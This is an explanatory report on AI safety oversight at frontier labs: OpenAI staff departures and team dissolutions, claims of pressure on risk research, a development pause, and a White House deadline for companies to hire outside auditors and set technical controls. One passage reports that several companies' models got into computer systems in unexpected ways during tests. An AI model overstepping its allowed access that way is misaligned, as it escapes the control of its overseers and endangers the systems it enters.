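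An older allegation more directly concerns whether insiders can speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. It later published MLE-bench and PaperBench, so any chilling effect did not stop all research on dangerous capabilities. But both papers were about what models can do, and a finding that criticised the company's conduct would probably have been harder to publish.

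Many other people who worked on safety at OpenAI have left, and the company has repeatedly broken up their teams. According to The Next Web, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, its AGI Readiness team that October, and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months. Jan Leike, who had co-led Superalignment, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Axios reported that in the summer of 2026 the company lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led AI safety teams there.

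Departures are ambiguous evidence, because people who are satisfied with a company seldom write essays about it, and most of these teams did not run the tests that decide whether OpenAI may release a model. But repeated reorganisation harms an assessment team. A finding can take months to act on, and someone with enough standing has to keep raising it.

Going public is risky for employees too. Bot Mutiny notes reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. No reports link the dismissals to Robinson's resignation. The allegations may well be correct, and every company has to protect some secrets, but researchers who see colleagues dismissed this way may become more cautious about sharing legitimate concerns with outsiders.

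In August, OpenAI paused parts of Astra's development, a decision that X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) attributes to internal evaluations. This is the best evidence that insiders can press an unwelcome finding. The assessment immediately set the company back, but the pause was short, and a Critical rating also advertises a powerful model. A result that made a model look both dangerous and useless would be a harder test of the company, but such results are rare because most dangerous abilities are also valuable.

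Benton's argument would apply even if companies never silenced their staff. He writes that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. An honest team with too few people and too little time would then report accurately on only a small part of the problem.

### Auditors by 31 December

On 3 December 2026, the White House announced dates for six companies that had signed its AI accord in September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the main commitment, which is to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety".

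| Deadline | What each company agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical controls on its models |
| 31 January 2027 | Finish its minimum standards for the controls, and try to convene an independent board committee to check that it is complying |

The internal team may make little difference at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which already have people doing such work. An outside auditor at all six companies would be a larger change, because most of the detailed outside reviews so far concern Anthropic, which chose to allow them.

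The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", a problem several of these companies had during tests that year. The plan would not check all their safety research. An auditor could confirm that a company monitors its agents properly without asking whether its biology tests measure anything useful, or what it left unpublished.

The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they have to finish their internal standards. Cotra had warned of a similar problem in September, when she said people were talking about auditing without having agreed on what to audit. In the month before the standards are due, an auditor could help a company write standards that somebody can check, but would then have to judge the company against rules the auditor had helped design.

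Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the commitments are voluntary and that the auditors have no set date to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, then release several new models before the auditor reports.
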